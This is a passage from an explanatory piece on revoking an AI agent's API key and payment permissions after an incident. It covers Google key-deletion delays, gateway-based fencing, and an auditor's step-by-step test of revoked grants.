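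Waiting until 4 November rules out the key being restored, but it doesn't show whether every Google server has applied the deletion. A faster type of key would shorten the likely delay but wouldn't settle the verdict, because without a guaranteed maximum the delay could still be longer than any measured so far. Google could settle it by guaranteeing a maximum delay or by telling customers when every server has applied a deletion.

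The operator can settle this for future incidents by moving the key into a gateway. The certificate would then cover the agent's calls to Google, and the gateway would block those calls at 09:40. This would mainly assume that the key had never left the gateway. The operator can also cover leaked copies by restricting the key to the gateway's network address before the agent starts work. Adding the restriction after a leak wouldn't settle the current case, because the new rule would also have to reach Google's servers.

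### Checking the certificate

Suppose the company asks an outside auditor to check the certificate. The auditor first matches each of the 12 queued refunds, by job number, to one receipt or one refusal. The log should show that the gateway accepted the three refunds before the fence and refused the other nine after it. To look for paths that the operator forgot, the auditor needs a list from another source. The company's bills are a good source because a second payment service would probably charge a fee.

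The auditor can then try to reuse a revoked permission without risking a real payment:

1. Start a copy of the gateway with the same software and settings, and connect it to a dummy payment provider that records requests but pays nothing.
2. Issue a test grant and use it for one refund. The gateway should accept it.
3. Queue another refund under the grant, revoke the grant and let the queue deliver the job. The gateway should refuse it.
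4. Repeat the call that succeeded in step 2, but with a new operation number. The gateway should refuse it.
5. Restart the gateway and try again, then restore a backup from before the revocation and try once more. The gateway should refuse both attempts.

Without the successful refund in step 2, a later refusal might only mean that the test connection was broken. Step 4 needs a new operation number because the gateway would refuse the old one as already used, even if the revocation had failed. For the same reason, the auditor should check that the gateway's log lists the revoked grant or its old epoch as the cause of each refusal.

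The copy may differ from the live gateway in ways nobody noticed. The auditor can compare digital fingerprints of their software and settings, then try a revoked test grant once on the live gateway. The test should request a one-cent refund to an account the company owns, so that an unexpected success does no harm.

A single call refused at the gateway because the grant was revoked shows that the gateway checked the grant. If every call goes through the same check and the same record, there is good reason to expect the next call to fail too. The refusal doesn't show whether calls that avoid the gateway would also fail.

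At Google, one refused call shows only that one server refused one request. When Leon sent requests from several regions after deleting a key, the median success rate over the whole delay was about 49% from the American and European locations and 22% from the Asian one. At the Asian rate, an auditor who made a single call would have a 78% chance of a refusal while the key still worked. More calls help, but less than one might expect. If one call in twenty still succeeded at random, the chance that 20 calls would all fail is

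$$0.95^{20} \approx 36\%.$$

If all 20 calls went to the same server, they might show little more than one call would.
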